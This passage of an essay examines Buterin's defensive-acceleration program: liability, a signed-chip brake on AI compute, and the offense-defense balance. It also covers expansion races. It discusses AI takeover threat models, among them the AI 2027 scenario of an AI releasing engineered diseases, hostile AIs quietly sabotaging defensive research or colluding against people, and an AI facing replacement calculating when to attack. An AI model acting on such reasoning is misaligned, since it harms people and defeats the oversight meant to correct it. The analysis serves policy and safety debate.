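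AI should shorten the parts of the work that are mostly thinking and programming, as Buterin expects. This will help formal verification more than work on indoor air. The more AI also speeds up research on attacks, the less it helps defenders get ahead.

Political support may also come too late. Nielsen observes that humanity has usually responded more strongly as a threat has grown. Governments dealt with the ozone hole through international agreements, for instance, and a mixture of policy and cheaper technology is helping with climate change. Those threats grew slowly enough for people to notice and respond, but an engineered pandemic might do most of its damage before the response began.

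### Making people pay for weak security

Since defenses may not be ready in time, Buterin looked for ways to slow the dangerous work or get people to prepare faster. He is wary of detailed rules because they go out of date. For example, SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for about $6 million, and other developers began using more of their computing power to run models than to train them.

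He prefers legal liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause without specifying what they must do to avoid it. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with an AI. He hopes this would favor tools that respond to a person at every stage over systems that pursue goals by themselves. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service.

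His most unusual proposal is to make owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment while causing a catastrophe. Suppose a company can secure its servers for $10,000 a year. If it doesn't, there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that an AI will hijack them and cause $50 million in damage to other people. Without liability, the company saves $10,000 a year by doing nothing. If it is liable, doing nothing has an expected cost of $50,000 a year, so it will pay for the security. Because the rule makes companies bear costs that would otherwise fall on strangers, it doesn't depend on generosity.

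The incentive disappears if the company is poor. A company with only $2 million to lose faces an expected cost of $2,000, because it would go bankrupt before paying more. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer would have to pay and could refuse to cover badly protected servers. Courts would also have to decide how to divide the blame when an AI passes through thousands of machines, many of which belong to victims.

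Liability can't do much about the worst cases. Buterin acknowledges that it doesn't apply to militaries and others who are above the law. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to file a lawsuit, so the rule could help prevent it only by making people careful about smaller disasters. He also warns that too much liability would keep small innovators out of the market.

### A brake on computing power

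If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years during a critical period. He thinks a year of wartime effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

In the more advanced version of Buterin's plan, manufacturers would put a secure chip in every new piece of industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop working unless it received a digital signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Consumer laptops would not need the chip. Buterin prefers this to a plan in which the United States wins the race and then forces China to accept limits, because his version would restrict everyone equally.

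Buterin's proposal keeps central control but divides it among the three bodies. Because all three signatures are required, any one body could stop the world's AI industry, and keep it stopped, by refusing to sign. This protects people if the other two are corrupt or careless, but a government that controlled one body could use the same power for blackmail.

The brake would also take years to build. If the chip went only into new machines and total AI computing power doubled every year, the new machines would take about three years and four months to make up 90 percent of the total. Retiring or modifying old machines would shorten this. If only three years were left, people would still have to start almost immediately.

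Better methods would also make the pause less effective over time. If they kept halving the computation needed for a task every nine months, then two years after a 90 percent cut in hardware, the remaining tenth could do about 63 percent as much as all of it could at the start. With a 99 percent cut, the figure would be about 6 percent. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but the calculation supports the deeper cut.

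A critic quoted by Coinlive called the proposal naive without military enforcement, which the critic did not expect. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting and replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. More recently, Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported on 3 November that he considers a brake on AI hopeless, and Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported six days later that he backs slowing the race to build data centers. These views are compatible, since a person can support a slowdown and expect it to fail.

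### Whether a program with a brake is still acceleration

A program that has to slow dangerous AI as well as fund defenses can still be differential technology development. The aim is for defenses to arrive first, and either speeding up the defenses or slowing down the AI can help. Suppose defenses will take eight years and dangerous AI will take five. Funding that brings the defenses forward to six years is not enough, and neither is a two-year pause by itself, which delays the AI to seven. With both, the defenses arrive a year before the AI. Bostrom's original proposal in 2002 also combined speeding up protective technologies with slowing down dangerous ones.

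The proposed pause fits less well with the rest of Buterin's argument. He rejects slowing technology in general because those who cheat will get ahead, and anyone running a secret data center would have the same advantage during a pause. He answers that the pause would be brief, that inspectors could check hardware at random, and that even an imperfect cut in computing power might decide a fast contest with a runaway AI. Nielsen is more hopeful about restraint, and notes that people gave up asbestos, leaded fuel and ozone-destroying chemicals even though they were profitable. But in those cases the harm was already visible and substitutes were available.

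A pause would also hold back some defenses, because the models that find flaws and write proofs run on the same hardware. The pause is all-or-nothing, so it would not allow exceptions for these models. Defenders would gain most from a pause by using it for work that needs people more than chips, such as installing software fixes, stockpiling respirators and cleaning the air in buildings.

Neither funding nor a temporary brake would resolve Nielsen's deepest worry, which is that "recipes for ruin" may exist. These are technologies that, once discovered, would be as destructive and easy to make as the homemade nuclear bomb Bostrom imagined. If there are any, he thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid discovering them. He considers d/acc very sensible if there are none, and a good start if there are some.

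### A defense that came early and one that came late

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption most people relied on. Nobody could build such a computer, so companies had little reason to spend much on replacing the encryption, and governments paid for much of the early work. The European Union put about 4 million euros into one research project from 2015, and in December 2016 the US standards agency NIST opened a public contest for new methods. Researchers submitted 82 designs and spent years attacking one another's work, and in 2022 one researcher broke a finalist over a weekend on a laptop.

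NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after a contest lasting seven years and eight months. No quantum computer could yet break the encryption in common use. Zvi reports that in early December 2026, after AI had exposed weaknesses in other encryption, eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum methods. If NIST had started its contest only then and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in August 2034.

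But the funding sped up the design of the new encryption, which protects only those who install it. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems to it would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035, and most of that work remained when the warning came.

Funding failed to speed up a new anthrax vaccine. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Congress responded in 2004 with Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines and vaccines against such attacks. That November the government promised VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would get most of the money only on delivery.

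VaxGen had trouble keeping its vaccine stable and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. The government canceled the contract in December 2006 without receiving any doses. Government auditors later found that officials had signed the contract too early in the vaccine's development. The contract gave VaxGen a customer for the finished vaccine, but the company also needed money and expertise to finish it. Another company's newer anthrax vaccine won US approval in July 2023, more than 18 years after the VaxGen contract.

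No large anthrax attack came in the meantime, so the delay did no known harm. Congress also changed how it paid for such work. The month the contract ended, it created BARDA, an agency that could pay companies for reaching intermediate stages of development. In 2020, BARDA helped pay for Moderna's Covid vaccine.

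## Whether a defensive advantage lasts

A defense that arrives in time can still fail later, because attackers find a way around it or the people it protects stop funding it. If every defensive advantage ends in one of these ways, d/acc can postpone aggression, but defenders will have to keep restoring their advantage before attackers can exploit its loss.

### Six centuries of war deaths

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, found little sign of lasting shifts in the offense-defense balance. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have neither overrun every network nor been shut out for good. US military spending on cybersecurity grew about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in step with the online part of the economy. Sequencing a human genome became about a million times cheaper without any visible change in biological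 attacks. The share of the world's people who died in war each year shows no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from horses and swords to tanks and aircraft.

Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes it easier to seize things also makes it harder to keep them.

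If he is right, defense won't collapse without d/acc, but d/acc probably can't produce a lasting shift toward defense. His evidence on hacking ends before AI models could take over a company network by themselves.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a published reply, objects that war deaths don't measure the balance. Theorists expect more wars when attack is easy, but longer ones when defense is easy, as in the trenches of the First World War. Deaths could therefore stay level even if the balance shifted a lot. Territory may be a better guide, since successful conquest leaves fewer and larger states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1 percent. This is weak evidence of a long-term shift toward attack, because states have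 also grown by purchase, federation and settlement.

The worst wars have become deadlier as well. According to the reply's reading of the same data, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several in each later century did. One reader answered that earlier wars could be just as terrible for those involved. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the world total. On this view, wars now involve more countries at once, which is different from weapons outpacing defenses.

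The most damaging objection in the reply is that a stable average doesn't help a group that is conquered even once. In the raiding model, raiders decline by 5 percent relative to peaceful agents in each season of strong defense and grow by 10 percent in each season of weak defense. Over a long period they lose ground as long as defense is strong in at least about 65 percent of seasons, so selection against raiding can continue even if defense fails quite often. But this assumes that the peaceful agents survive each bad season. If a conqueror can take everything in one bad season, later seasons of strong defense can't make up for it, and a conqueror who expects the opportunity to be brief has more reason to strike at once.

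### Defenders who simply spend more

Another explanation for the stability is that people buy more protection when weapons improve. Assassins killed three US presidents between 1865 and 1901, when a gunman had to get close. Accurate rifles then let assassins shoot from half a kilometer away, but they have killed only one president since 1901, because the Secret Service put presidents in armored cars and behind bulletproof glass.

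The same reasoning limits the harm to expect from future weapons. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The most the drones can cost its navy is the loss of the ship, and the navy will pay for any reliable protection that costs less than that. Targets can therefore afford to spend more on stopping weapons that threaten greater losses.

This works best for a target like a president, who has an agency for protection, unlike a local journalist who fears the same drones. It also assumes that an effective defense exists and that people have time to build it. Predators and prey usually adapt to each other over many generations, but the dodo, which had never had to fear people, died out within about a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius in 1598.

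The equilibrium argument also raises a problem for d/acc, because if defenders spend more when attack gets easier, they will also spend less when defense gets easier. Suppose the residents of a town tolerate a 1 percent yearly chance of burglary and each pay $300 for guards to keep it there. If a new lock does the same job for $30, they can dismiss the guards, and the burglary rate might stay the same. Each resident saves $270, but the town has as many burglars as before. A program meant to reduce the number of aggressive agents therefore needs defenses that people keep after the danger has fallen.

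### The cost of upkeep

The raiding model can be extended to include what defenders pay. Suppose a defense costs 0.3 a season and cuts a raid's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, and a successful raid costs the victim 10. Each raider makes one raid a season against a random agent. If a share r of all agents are raiders, each agent faces r raids a season on average, and the defense saves its owner

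r × (0.6 − 0.3) × 10 = 3r

This is more than 0.3 only while raiders make up over 10 percent of agents. Below that share, the defense uses up more than it saves, and agents begin to drop it.

Raiders then find easier targets. If a share u of agents are undefended, and a raid still costs 4 and wins 10, the average gain from a raid is

10 × (0.3 + 0.3u) − 4 = 3u − 1

so raiding pays once more than a third of agents are undefended. Together, the two thresholds produce a cycle:

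| Raiders | Undefended | Net gain from having the defense | Average gain from a raid | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | +0.30 | −1.0 | Raiders decline |
| 8% | 0% | −0.06 | −1.0 | People drop the defense |
| 8% | 50% | −0.06 | +0.5 | Raiders increase |
| 15% | 50% | +0.15 | +0.5 | People buy the defense again |

With the growth rates from the earlier illustration, in a population that starts with 20 percent raiders and universal defense, the share of raiders takes 16 seasons to fall below 10 percent. It then fluctuates around 10 percent and never reaches zero. The swings are larger if people are slow to notice changes in the danger.

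A more effective defense doesn't end the cycle. If it cut the chance of a successful raid to 0.1 instead of 0.3, people would still drop it once raiders fell to 6 percent of agents. Reducing the upkeep can lower that share further. With the original defense, the share at which people drop it is the upkeep divided by 3, so an upkeep of 0.03 lowers it from 10 percent to 1 percent. If the defense is built in and needs no upkeep, nobody gains by removing it. Raiders then continue to lose an average of 1 per raid, and their share keeps falling.

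Smallpox vaccination shows how a defense can lapse when it carries risks and the threat recedes. The United States stopped routinely vaccinating children in 1972 because the disease had been absent from the country for more than twenty years and the vaccine occasionally killed people. The decision was sensible, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. But most people alive today have never had the vaccine, so smallpox would be a much more effective weapon now than in 1950. Some governments stockpile the vaccine instead, which is cheaper and safer than vaccinating everyone but slower to protect people.

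An engine immobilizer is a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key. It is cheap to install, needs almost no maintenance, and no owner would bother to remove it. The European Union required immobilizers in new cars from 1998, and the economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that they roughly halved car theft in the Netherlands, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Canada has required them since 2007. The United States never has, and Hyundai and Kia left them out of many cheaper models sold there. Thefts rose sharply in American cities after videos showed how to start those cars with a USB cable. The videos also let people see that the method worked, which encourages others to copy an attack.

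Thieves still stole cars after immobilizers were introduced. They learned to pick up the radio signal of a keyless fob inside a house and relay it to the car outside. In this case the advantage shrank because of an invention, even though the owners had kept their defense, so building in a defense prevents only the decline that comes from neglect.

Many of the technologies that Buterin favors need upkeep. Filters use electricity and clog, ultraviolet lamps wear out, and stockpiled respirators expire. After ten years without a pandemic, administrators at a school with a tight budget will be tempted to switch off its filters. A building code that requires clean air removes the choice, as fire codes do for sprinklers, but voters can repeal a code when the danger seems remote. A verified program is closer to an immobilizer because its proof needs no upkeep unless programmers change the code, in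 which case they must extend the proof.

### Who will still be building defenses in 2200

Because attackers keep inventing, someone has to keep inventing defenses. That requires d/acc's culture to outlive its founders. The LessWrong reply that raised this problem questions whether culture alone can ensure that people in 2200 still build only what d/acc's criteria allow. Cultures can last that long, since religions have lasted far longer and markets and democracy have lasted for centuries. But incentives often shape a culture, and people who find d/acc's rules burdensome may abandon them. The reply favors giving future generations a reason to act in a certain way rather than a tradition of doing so.

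If each generation has a 90 percent chance of passing the criteria on to the next, the criteria have a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of surviving seven generations, or about 175 years.

The Mohists, ancient Chinese philosophers who taught siege defense, are a discouraging precedent. Their school faded after the state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC. Some of their chapters on defending cities survive, but no organized group remained to improve the methods or help besieged cities.

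This objection is weaker against defenses that reward whoever keeps them. Drivers can benefit from an immobilizer even if they have never heard of d/acc, and a vaccine recipe remains available once it is published. The objection is much stronger against the program's demand for restraint. An engineer who refuses to build a profitable weapon gives up income that a less scrupulous engineer can take, so competition works against a culture of restraint in every generation.

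Decentralized defenses may also depend on central suppliers. A village can run on its own solar panels, but only large manufacturers can make them cheaply. The village is independent until the panels wear out, perhaps after thirty years, and then it needs the manufacturers again.

### Attackers more capable than people

Tabarrok's explanation for the stable balance assumes that attackers are vulnerable to their own weapons, which may not be true of AI. As the reply points out, an AI that no longer needed human workers could make the air unbreathable with little danger to itself, while people would have to live in sealed shelters. It could also use weapons that people could not understand or operate, or disempower people before they could copy its weapons.

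*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes such an attack. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects nearly everyone with a dozen engineered diseases in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives one side extraordinary new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly as they are, even though its doctors can cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and a general boost to immunity by 1.5. Combined, these would cut spread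 by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles, in which one case typically leads to 12 to 18 others among people without immunity. These estimates are guesses about future technology, and the care-home trials found far smaller effects from today's air-cleaning equipment.

He says the defense would work only under three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, so that the hostile AI does not control all of it. The AI must be unable to hack every region's defenses at once. And it must not dominate public debate so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defenses. He expects that developers with strong AI will eventually find the flaws in critical software before they release it. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own loyal AI assistants that warn them of manipulation. Since it would be hard to give everyone one within a few years, he would start with the officials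 and programmers who make the important decisions.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that there may be no friendly second-strongest AI. In the darker ending, nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone, so a personal assistant would be no more trustworthy than Consensus-1. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably decide the contest. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that.

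In the same discussion, Abram Demski points out that the defenses would come from AI. If the best systems were all hostile and working together, they could fail to invent the crucial defense or produce a poor version of it. Tom Davidson thinks this would be risky for them, because a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses, ask human experts for a separate list, and become suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. People already disagree about which precautions AI companies should take, so they probably wouldn't agree that a missing project proved bad intentions. Davidson's test could still catch clumsy sabotage, but he admits that a company might not make the effort to run it.

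Davidson also doubts that six months would be decisive, because large physical projects take years. This argument is good if the attacker has to build factories and drones first, but weak if the attacker can use existing computers and laboratories, since the defenders then face years of construction. Downloadable models trail the leading ones by only months in cyber ability, which makes this distinction important and favors defenses that people install before they need them.

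More competitors would not necessarily help. Lukas Finnveden expects that several hostile AIs would cooperate against people and divide the gains. Another participant suggests that one of them might instead side with humanity in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources, which is more than the third it would get from an equal split among three AIs. Thane Ruthenis objects that people could not enforce such a deal, because the AI could betray them once it no longer needed them.

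### Defenders who have to obey the law

A defensive AI that faithfully serves its owners has to act within the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. It can't copy itself onto strangers' servers, spend stolen money or trick people into working for it, as a hostile AI can. Unless it works for the police, it probably can't legally shut down another company's AI without the owner's consent, and even the police need evidence of a crime. They would have no grounds to act against an AI that gained control entirely legally, by buying companies and winning contracts.

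The lawful side also has advantages, because it can raise money openly, hire staff, share warnings and call on governments for help. This is largely why police usually prevail over criminals who ignore the rules that police follow. Legislators could also give defensive AI more freedom. But an AI with permission to enter other people's systems and disable what it finds there would be dangerous if its owners became aggressive, and it would need very reliable oversight.

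An organization's mandate can also limit where its defensive AI acts. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers a hostile AI that escapes into space and builds up its strength there. It might then attack Earth with an enormous laser or a large meteorite. A defensive AI that belonged to a police force or a software company might have no mandate to follow it into space, and defenses on the ground could not stop the attack.

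### Whether one weak domain is enough

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a related objection to Buterin's first essay. AI will speed up research in every field, and a single field that produces a weapon defenders can't stop may be enough to cause extinction, so defenders would have to be lucky in all of them.

An attacker's chance of success depends on whether it has to get through several defenses or can choose among several routes. An attack that must pass three independent barriers, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, succeeds one time in a thousand. But an attacker that tries five independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, succeeds 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If defenders bring four of the routes down to 1 percent but the fifth succeeds 60 percent of the time, the attacker's overall chance is about 62 percent. Nearly all of the danger then comes from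 the fifth route, and further work on the other four would barely reduce it.

Buterin's answer is that strong defenses in one domain can make up for weak defenses in another. This is true only if an attacker has to get through both, because an attacker who can choose between them will choose the weaker one. He also told 80,000 Hours that better cybersecurity would disable every takeover plan that involves hacking, but how much this helps depends on how many plans don't involve hacking.

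Buterin's later argument about deterrence is stronger, because it can work even when an attacker has a choice of routes. He writes that an already powerful AI has good reason not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part. Suppose such an AI values its present position at 60 and complete control at 100, and would lose everything if its attack failed. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. With the fifth route at 60 percent, the overall chance of 62 percent is just enough to justify an attack. If defenders bring that route down to 50 percent, the overall chance falls to about 52 percent, and the AI does better by staying peaceful, even though attack still has the advantage in that domain.

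This deterrence disappears if the AI has little to lose. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months might value its position at only 5, and would then attack if it saw more than a 5 percent chance of success. People would also be relying on the AI's estimate of its chances. If the AI overestimated its chances, people would face roughly even odds of losing everything.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that it is better to "armor the sheep" than to hunt the wolves, but he thinks some dangers can only be handled by hunting the wolves. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because dressing everyone in body armor is impractical. He thinks superintelligence is similar, so the most powerful AI at any time has to be trustworthy. This conclusion is sound if one actor gets far ahead. Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic in that situation, and concludes that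 nobody should be allowed to get so far ahead. Both expect defense to fail against an attacker with an overwhelming lead, but they disagree about whether people can prevent such a lead.

### What could make an advantage permanent

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin finds it plausible that fully developed technology will be reasonably good for defenders. But he expects a rough transition, because sudden advances tempt people to seize things they couldn't take before.

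*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains why a defensive advantage might one day last. Past periods of strong defense ended because somebody always invented a new means of attack. At technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything useful, no new invention would upset the balance. If defense still had the advantage then, it could keep it indefinitely.

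A defensive advantage may last permanently if the risk of losing it keeps falling, but a constant risk, even a low one, would eventually end it. Suppose the chance that a new invention overturns the advantage is 5 percent in each decade. The advantage then has a 60 percent chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If discoveries instead become rarer, so that the risk starts at 5 percent and halves every decade, the chance that the advantage lasts forever is about 90 percent.

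Distance might give defenders the final advantage. Wiblin (2026) discusses AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy and have nothing left to invent. The attacker's most frightening weapon is a combined laser of 10³⁵ watts, which could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. Its beam would arrive without warning. But light takes 2.5 million years to travel between the Andromeda galaxy and ours, so the attacker would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach them. It could hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that change course at random.

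Projectiles can steer toward a moving target, but they are slower than light. At 90 percent of the speed of light, they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch. A defender would only have to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. An invasion fleet would have to brake for thousands of years in full view. Even an attacker that wanted only to turn matter into paper clips would make more of them by staying at home.

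The conclusion assumes that known physics is nearly complete, and readers objected that faster-than-light travel would change everything. They also asked what happens if one side is a billion years ahead and can send more projectiles than the other can deflect. The defender also has to be dispersed, mobile and watchful before the attack begins, whereas people today all live on one planet whose orbit is predictable far into the future. If the analysis is correct, the kind of civilization that would have the advantage does not exist yet, and a conflict on Earth could decide who becomes that civilization.

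For a defensive advantage to last from now until then, several conditions would have to hold. People would have to maintain their defenses during long periods of peace, either because upkeep is negligible or because the law requires it. No actor could get so far ahead that its rivals' defenses stopped mattering. For any method of attack that could win by itself, there would have to be either a defense or a penalty that made using it not worth the risk. These conditions would all have to hold through the fastest period of invention, when the balance between attack and defense is likely to shift most often.

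A permanent defensive advantage also has a drawback. Forethought notes that if defense always wins, the initial distribution of resources could last forever. The defenses would protect whoever held the resources when the advantage became permanent, including an agent that had seized them the year before.

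## Races to expand without attacking anyone

An expansion race is a competition to grow, or to claim unowned resources first, without attacking anyone. A perfect defense would let every agent keep what it has, but it would not give anyone a claim to unowned resources. An agent that never loses anything can still become unimportant if others grow faster. This is a problem for the sixth premise, that the competition remaining once attack no longer benefits the attacker does not favor traits as unwelcome as aggression.

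Suppose two blocs of countries start out equally rich, and neither can ever conquer the other. One reinvests most of what it produces and grows at 5 percent a year. The other spends more on leisure and on care for the old, and grows at 2 percent. If growth compounds continuously, then after t years

slower bloc's share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.03t))

| Years | Slower bloc's wealth | Faster bloc's wealth | Slower bloc's share |
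|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 12 | 18% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 148 | 5% |
| 200 | 55 | 22,000 | 0.2% |

After a century, the slower-growing bloc is seven times as rich as before, but its share of total wealth has fallen from half to about 5 percent. Selection has made heavy reinvestment the dominant trait, even though neither bloc attacked the other.

The work describing such races was not written to criticize Buterin. Two of the main papers are much older than d/acc, and Assadi discusses defense in general. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) comes closest to stating the objection, though it is about governing space. It argues that even if every star system could easily defend itself, people would still have a reason to grab resources as fast as possible, and might waste much of what they grabbed.

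### Settlers at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what such a race would select for. In his model, settlers send small ships to distant stars, build up resources there and launch more ships. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty stars, so each star belongs to whoever lands first. Later arrivals cannot take it, so defense in the model is already close to perfect.

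Many ships die on the way. A settlement keeps its place at the frontier only if

ships it launches ÷ ships needed for one to survive the trip ≥ 1

The strategy with the highest average speed wins among those that meet this condition, counting time spent at each star as well as in flight. If settlers at the front could more than replace themselves, some could leave a little earlier with fewer ships and pull ahead. So at the very edge, only one ship from each settlement survives, on average, to found another.

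Suppose stars are 10 light-years apart and ships take 20 years to travel between them. A settlement's wealth doubles every 5 years, and after 30 years it can afford just enough ships if it spends everything on them. Settlers who keep half of their wealth to live on must wait for one more doubling, so they take 55 years per star instead of 50. By the hundredth star they are 500 years behind, and every place they reach already has an owner.

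The winners in this model hurry, accept enormous losses and keep nothing in reserve. They also work hard to toughen their ships, because in Hanson's calculations a million ships that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. He expects few of them to stay behind the frontier, and those few to rush to catch up. In 1998 Wei Dai asked him whether the pressure might apply only at the borders between competing regions and not in their interiors. Hanson doubted that the interiors would escape it for very long, but said that somebody would have to work out a model.

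His paper quotes an older, more hopeful selection argument from the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who reasoned in 1983 that violent civilizations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons. The survivors would be peaceful, and so the least likely to build empires across the galaxy. This resembles the hope that better defenses will make aggressive agents rarer, and it has the same gap, because a civilization can respect all its neighbors and still be desperate to reach the empty stars first.

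The result depends on selection having enough time. Hanson assumes that settlers differ in what they want, or can come to differ, and that each settlement is free to act on its own wishes. *Space races* points out that his settlers also make short hops, so there are many generations. Ships that flew directly to distant galaxies would need only a few. If the hastier type gains 1 percent on the others in each generation, its numbers relative to theirs grow by about 5 percent in five generations and about 21,000-fold in a thousand.

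### Growth with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution describes what might happen inside such a society. In one of his scenarios, people copy their minds onto computers and then hire specialist modules to do part of their thinking. They rent a module for arithmetic instead of learning it, then others for language and eventually for running their own lives. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves cost more to run and lose business. The economy might end up as a network of efficient modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society because it would have great wealth but nobody to benefit from it.

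In his other scenario the workers remain conscious but have given up art, friendship, games and everything else that does not raise output. They spend their lives on repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He does not predict either outcome, but argues that we have no strong reason to rule them out, since the pleasures we value evolved under conditions that may not last.

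Population growth would make the pressure so severe. Average income has risen because the world economy has long grown faster than the population. Digital minds could double their numbers in days, and no economy could keep up. Even settlers who spread in all directions at the speed of light would increase the volume they had reached by only a third between years 100 and 110, while a population that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold. Incomes would fall until the minds could barely afford to copy themselves.

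This limit also applies to the two blocs. Growth of 5 percent a year cannot continue forever, because even a sphere expanding at the speed of light gains only 3 percent in volume in its hundredth year and 0.3 percent in its thousandth. The race ends when nothing is left to claim. If defense is strong at that point, each bloc keeps the share it has claimed.

Assadi combines the two ideas in what he calls Malthusian space colonization, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth keeps most people poor. In this scenario, agents that only want to copy themselves and claim more space gradually outcompete agents that want to use space for anything else. He suspects that today's wealth may be a short break between two eras in which most people live at subsistence. But he notes that practices that seem to hurt a country's competitiveness are widespread now. For instance,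 many governments restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. This kind of selection is evidently weak now, and his argument depends on it getting stronger when technological change slows.

### Would strong defense have saved the foragers?

The spread of farming is the best historical test of the objection, because farmers won through numbers as well as fighting. Assadi explains that farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so farming societies had more people. As these societies grew, they fought foragers over land and usually won. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming.

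Suppose foragers had been able to hold their land against anyone. If they and the farmers each had half of a region, and farmed land fed twenty times as many people as the same area of foraged land, only one person in 21 would be a forager. If there were empty land nearby, the farmers would have far more people to send there, and the foragers' share would fall further.

There is some evidence that foragers could last a long time beside farmers. In a cave in western Germany, Ruth Bollongino and colleagues found the remains of farmers and of people who lived largely on fish. The fishing people were still there about 2,000 years after farming reached the area, but they too eventually disappeared as a separate group.

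Foragers would also have had trouble proving what was theirs. A band may depend on a valley that it visits for three weeks each autumn, and a farmer who arrives in spring finds the valley empty. Whether the valley counts as unclaimed depends partly on who decides. A defense that protected only visibly occupied places would have let farmers settle much of the foragers' territory without believing they had attacked anyone.

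Strong defense would still have prevented massacres and expulsions, and more peoples might forage today. But nearly everyone would probably have ended up living by farming anyway. Archaeologists still debate how much of farming's spread came from migration, violence or imitation, and the mixture differed from place to place, so the test cannot show how large a share the foragers would have kept.

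### Buterin on standing still

Buterin uses similar reasoning when he argues that if we hold technology back, those who cheat will get ahead. The same argument applies to a country with excellent defenses that chooses to grow slowly, so he accepts much of the expansion objection while defending acceleration.

He does not answer it in his January 2025 essay. In the closest passage, he writes that humanity's "footprint" on the universe will only increase, so people must get better at keeping vulnerable people, animals and plants out of harm's way. This is again protection from injury, but a bloc whose share shrinks from half to 5 percent has not been injured.

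The program does suggest a partial answer, because open technology helps laggards catch up. Suppose the slower bloc can copy everything the leader invents, so that its economy is always 20 years behind the leader's, which grows at 5 percent a year. The slower bloc's share of their combined output then settles at about 27 percent. Copying helps if the bloc is slower because it lacks knowledge, but not if its people prefer to spend what they earn or others have already claimed the best sites.

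Buterin also hopes that people can keep pace with AI by merging with it. He would begin with AI tools that people direct, then connect people and tools more closely through brain-computer interfaces, and end with a superintelligence that tightly combines humans and machines. This would make people compete in the race rather than protect them from it. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, human-machine combinations that gave the human part less to do would outgrow the others.

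### Settling for a small share

Many people would happily live in the slower bloc. People there are safe, seven times as rich as their great-grandparents, and free to spend their time as they like. If they only want their own community to live well, it hardly matters to them how large the rest of the world becomes.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson grants that people with this attitude may be content to achieve their present values with the resources they can get, but says they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behavior. The 95 percent matters more than the 5 percent to anyone who cares about how most future beings live.

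Strong defense can even make things worse for such a person. Forethought points out that a cruel civilization could create suffering on an enormous scale, and if its defenses were good enough, nobody could stop it. The essay also mentions vacuum decay, a collapse of the present state of matter that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody knows whether a civilization could trigger it, but if one could, no defense would stop it, and the owner of a small share would be safe only as long as every other owner was careful.

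### Compete now, live later

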